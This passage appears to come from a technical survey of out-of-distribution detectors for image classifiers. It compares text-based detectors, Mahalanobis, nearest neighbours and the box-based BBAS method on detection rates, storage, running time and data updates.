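Detectors that use text did better on these images. They use models that match images with words to compare each image with the names of the familiar classes and a list of other names. The best of these detectors accepted about 51% of the unfamiliar images when the list contained close relatives of each class, written by a language model. The same model accepted only 6% when the list included the correct names of the unfamiliar objects. Its features therefore contained enough information to separate most of the images, but the detector needed the right names to compare them with. Tests on natural datasets like these don't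 show how a detector handles inputs built to imitate the training features.

There is much less evidence outside image classification. In the text experiments by Gulati and colleagues, k-means, nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis scored within 0.1 points of one another on CLINC150. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Its eight standard detectors include a Mahalanobis score, which measures how unusual the states or changes of state in the system's recorded behaviour are and doesn't use a classifier's hidden layers.

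### Storage and running time

BBAS needs less storage than nearest neighbours but far more than Mahalanobis. These are the approximate amounts for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with 22 clusters per class for BBAS:

| Detector | What it stores | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | 100 means and one covariance matrix | 0.3 million |
| One box per class, default BBAS layers | 100 boxes over 3,584 features | 0.7 million |
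| BBAS, penultimate layer | 2,200 boxes over 512 features | 2.3 million |
| BBAS, default layers | 2,200 boxes over 3,584 features | 15.8 million |
| Nearest neighbours, penultimate layer | 50,000 vectors of 512 features | 25.6 million |
| Nearest neighbours, default BBAS layers | 50,000 vectors of 3,584 features | 179.2 million |

With the same features, BBAS stores about an eleventh as many numbers as nearest neighbours. Each cluster's box needs two numbers per feature, so storage falls by a factor of half the average cluster size, and clusters here average about 23 images. On CIFAR-10, where the clusters contain about 71 images, the default version stores only 5 million numbers.

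The differences in storage matter more on ImageNet-1K, where BBAS monitors one convolutional layer. If that layer has 2,048 channels, like the last one in a standard ResNet-50, the boxes hold about 560 million numbers, which take up 2.2 GB at four bytes each. Storing all the penultimate-layer features takes about 10 GB, and Mahalanobis takes about 25 MB.

Yahiaoui and colleagues built the boxes for CIFAR-100 in 60 seconds. Running the training images through the network took 46 seconds, and clustering took nearly all of the remaining 14. The other feature-based detectors also have to run the training images through the network, so clustering accounts for most of the extra time.

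With the basic score, which checks only the 22 boxes of the predicted class, processing the whole test set took 4.8 seconds, of which scoring took 0.8. The averaged score checks all 2,200 boxes, or about 15.8 million limits per image. A direct nearest-neighbour search over the penultimate-layer features uses 25.6 million stored numbers per image, so the averaged score loses most of the speed advantage, and a search index could make the nearest-neighbour search faster. Skipping classes with almost no probability would reduce the work for BBAS with little effect on the score.

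Adding familiar data to a box is easy, because the detector only compares the new feature values with the recorded limits and widens the box where necessary. Removing an image is harder if it set one of the limits, because finding the new limit requires the features of the remaining images in the cluster. Anyone who expects to delete training data therefore has to keep those features or be able to recompute them.
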